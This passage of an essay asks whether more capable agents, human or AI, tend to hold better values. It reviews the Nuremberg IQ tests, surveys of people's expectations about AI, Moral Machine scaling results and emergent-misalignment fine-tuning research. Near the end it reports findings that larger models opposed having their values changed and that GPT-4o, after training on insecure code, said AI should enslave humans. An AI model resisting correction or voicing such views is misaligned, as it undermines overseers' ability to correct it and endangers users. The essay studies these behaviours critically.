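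The scientists who could have stayed safely are better evidence. Erwin Schrödinger, who was not Jewish, left Germany in 1933. Max von Laue stayed and openly defended Jewish colleagues. But Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, supported Hitler and campaigned against what they called "Jewish physics". Many others carried on with their work.

Evidence from the Nuremberg trials seems to point the other way. The American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave an intelligence test to 21 of the leading Nazis awaiting trial. Their average IQ was about 128, roughly the top 3% of the population. The economist Hjalmar Schacht scored highest, with 143, and Hermann Göring scored 138. Only Julius Streicher, the publisher of an antisemitic newspaper, scored below 110.

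These scores show that high intelligence did not stop several men from organising mass murder. It does not follow that intelligence makes people more likely to become Nazis. People who reach the top of any government are probably cleverer than average, and the court acquitted three of the 21 defendants, including Schacht.

The scientists and the defendants are best treated as case reports, because neither group is a representative sample. Aaronson's scientists are famous for their discoveries, and Gilbert tested his subjects because the Allies had charged them with terrible crimes. To estimate how intelligence affected support for Nazism, we would need test scores for a broad sample of Germans and records of what each of them did.

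### What people expect of intelligent agents

The evidence from people is weak and mixed, but many people expect a strong link. Myers and Everett investigated these expectations in nine studies with nearly 4,000 participants in Britain. They preregistered all nine, recording their plans before collecting the data. They asked only what people believed, so they didn't have to assume that any agent's values were better than another's. But they had to decide what counted as morality, and they chose things like caring about others and avoiding harm.

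In one study, participants read about a character with very low intelligence, either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Then a new pill made Tom superhumanly intelligent, or a machine learning breakthrough did the same for OmegaAI. Participants rated the character as more moral afterwards, and the increase was larger for the AI.

One explanation is that people take "intelligence" to include good judgement. To avoid this, the researchers told the 362 participants in Study 2b to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals. They also asked separately about two aspects of morality, competence and motivation. Moral competence meant understanding moral norms, predicting the moral results of actions and explaining why an action was right or wrong. Moral motivation meant wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair.

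Participants reasonably expected greater intelligence to improve moral competence the most, but they also expected it to improve moral motivation (*d* = 1.07 for OmegaAI and *d* = 0.56 for Tom). *d* is the average rise in the rating divided by the standard deviation of the rises. If the rises followed a bell curve, about 86% of the participants who read about OmegaAI rated its moral motivation higher after it became more intelligent, and about 71% of those who read about Tom rated his higher.

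These effects are large for a description that mentions only skill at achieving goals. The difference between Tom and the AI is less certain. In Study 3, the researchers asked another 365 people directly how much the increase in intelligence would change each agent's moral motivation. The effects were almost the same, at 0.92 for the AI and 0.89 for the human.

In Study 3, participants expected both agents to be more trustworthy, but also more dangerous, if they were more intelligent. They may have thought that an intelligent agent would probably mean well but could do more damage if it didn't.

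The halo effect, a general tendency to assume that good qualities go together, might explain part of this. Myers and Everett think it cannot explain all of it, because the effects were uneven. For example, making an agent more moral raised its perceived intelligence by more than making it more intelligent raised its perceived morality.

These studies help explain why arguments from intelligence to good values can seem convincing without a stated premise linking the two, since many readers will supply one themselves. The studies cannot show whether the participants were right.

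### Larger models and human moral judgements

If people judge by the AI systems they have used, their expectations may be roughly accurate. Takemoto (2026) tested 75 versions of language models in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* and found that larger ones came closer to human moral preferences. The models ranged from 270 million to about a trillion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

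Takemoto used the Moral Machine as his standard for moral judgement. This online experiment collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. He gave most models 10,000 crash scenarios, and 5,000 to the slower models that reason at length before they answer. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the age, number and social status of the people and whether they were crossing the road legally.

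For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much it affected a model's choices. Suppose that replacing elderly people with young ones raises the chance that a model will save them by 40 percentage points. The model's score for age is then 0.4. Each model has nine such scores, and so does the average human. Takemoto treated each set of nine as a point in space and measured the distance between the model and the human average. He found that the distance *D* shrinks with the model's size *S* roughly as

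*D* ∝ *S*^−0.10.

A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to human preferences, and a model about a thousand times as large is half as far from them. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length were also closer to human preferences, especially if they were small.

Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto had found a similar trend with fewer models in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024). But they also found that newer versions of a model were not consistently closer to human preferences than older ones, although developers usually release a new version because it is more capable.

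These results are evidence of better values only if it is better to agree with the average person. That seems right when people prefer to save more lives. But participants in the Moral Machine also tended to save fit people over large ones, and people of high social status over those of low status. A model that gave every life equal weight would therefore be further from the human average, though many people would think its values were better.

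These tests may also measure knowledge of human values more than the values themselves. Language models learn to predict text that people have written, and larger models predict it better. A larger model should therefore be better at giving the answer most people would give, just as it is better at naming capital cities. A model can give that answer without holding the values behind it.

### The effect of training

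The most serious problem with generalising from these models is that their developers trained them to behave well. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers also train models to follow written principles, and test for bad behaviour by trying to provoke it. The companies that can afford to build the most capable models can also afford a lot of this training and testing.

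Training is therefore a confounder, meaning something that affects both of the traits we are comparing, or that varies with one and affects the other. For example, faster cars might have better brakes because manufacturers know that fast cars would otherwise be dangerous. Doubling the power of an old car's engine would not improve its brakes.

Myers and Everett think that the correlation between capability and morality in AI systems is largely due to deliberate safety work of this kind. If so, people who expect smarter systems to be more moral could be roughly right about current products, but for the wrong reason. They would be wrong if a company cut its spending on safety, or if someone released a capable model without safety training.

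Takemoto tried to rule out some other explanations by controlling for model family, such as Llama or Qwen, and for release date, a rough measure of improvements in training. The link with size remained, and release date made no detectable difference. But 95% of the models came from 2024 or 2025, so training methods had little time to change. Release date also doesn't measure how much safety training a particular model received.

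The choice of models made the confounder harder to rule out. Takemoto preferred versions that developers had trained to follow instructions or hold conversations, because models without this training often give unreliable answers. This was sensible, since he might otherwise have mistaken confused answers for bad values, but it meant that nearly all of the models had received the kind of training that might explain the result.

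Researchers also usually test models that companies have released. If a company builds a very capable model, finds that it behaves badly and withholds it, that model never enters the sample, which makes capability look better for values than it is.

A better test would use several families of models. The models within each family would differ only in size and receive identical training. Some families would be trained to be helpful, some to be cruel, and some would receive no moral training. If the larger models in every family were kinder than the smaller ones, that would be strong evidence that capability itself improves values. If the larger models in the cruel families were more effectively cruel, that would suggest that capability mainly helps a model learn whatever its developers teach it.

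### More coherent preferences

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, then checked the answers for consistency with each other rather than for agreement with people. More capable models had more coherent preferences, and circular preferences were very rare in the largest ones.

This supports the first half of the bridge premise, that better reasoning makes preferences more coherent. The other findings were less favorable to the second half, that more coherent preferences are better. The researchers inferred from the models' choices that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, valued one life in Japan about as much as ten lives in the United States. They also found that larger models were more opposed to having their values changed. If these results are right, the models became more consistent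 without becoming fairer, and would resist correction more.

The results may be wrong, because the models had to choose one of the two outcomes even if they had no real preference. A person forced to choose between saving a life in Japan and one in the United States might also give an answer she would not act on. But this doubt applies equally to the finding about coherence, so anyone who thinks the models' answers reveal real and increasingly coherent preferences has to take the unequal treatment of lives seriously too.

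### Changing values without increasing capability

Experiments that change a model's training can separate values from capability, which surveys of finished models cannot do. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with code that had security flaws, without warning the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

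On a selected set of questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave none on the same questions. The researchers had to assume that it is bad to recommend enslaving people, which few readers will dispute.

Betley and his colleagues also trained some models on secure code and others on the same kind of insecure code, but with the user requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Neither group showed the same broad change, so the flawed code alone did not cause it. The apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered.

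The training did not make GPT-4o more intelligent or much less intelligent, yet its answers became morally far worse. This is good evidence that a system's values can change while its capability stays about the same, at least if we judge its values by what it writes. It is also direct evidence about cause, because the researchers changed the training themselves and compared the results.

The experiment gives some support to a weaker version of Railton's hypothesis that moral learning is connected with other learning. Training the model to deceive users about code also affected what it wrote about people and power, which suggests that its moral responses are linked. But the link allowed them to get worse together, and the model's general capability did not prevent this.
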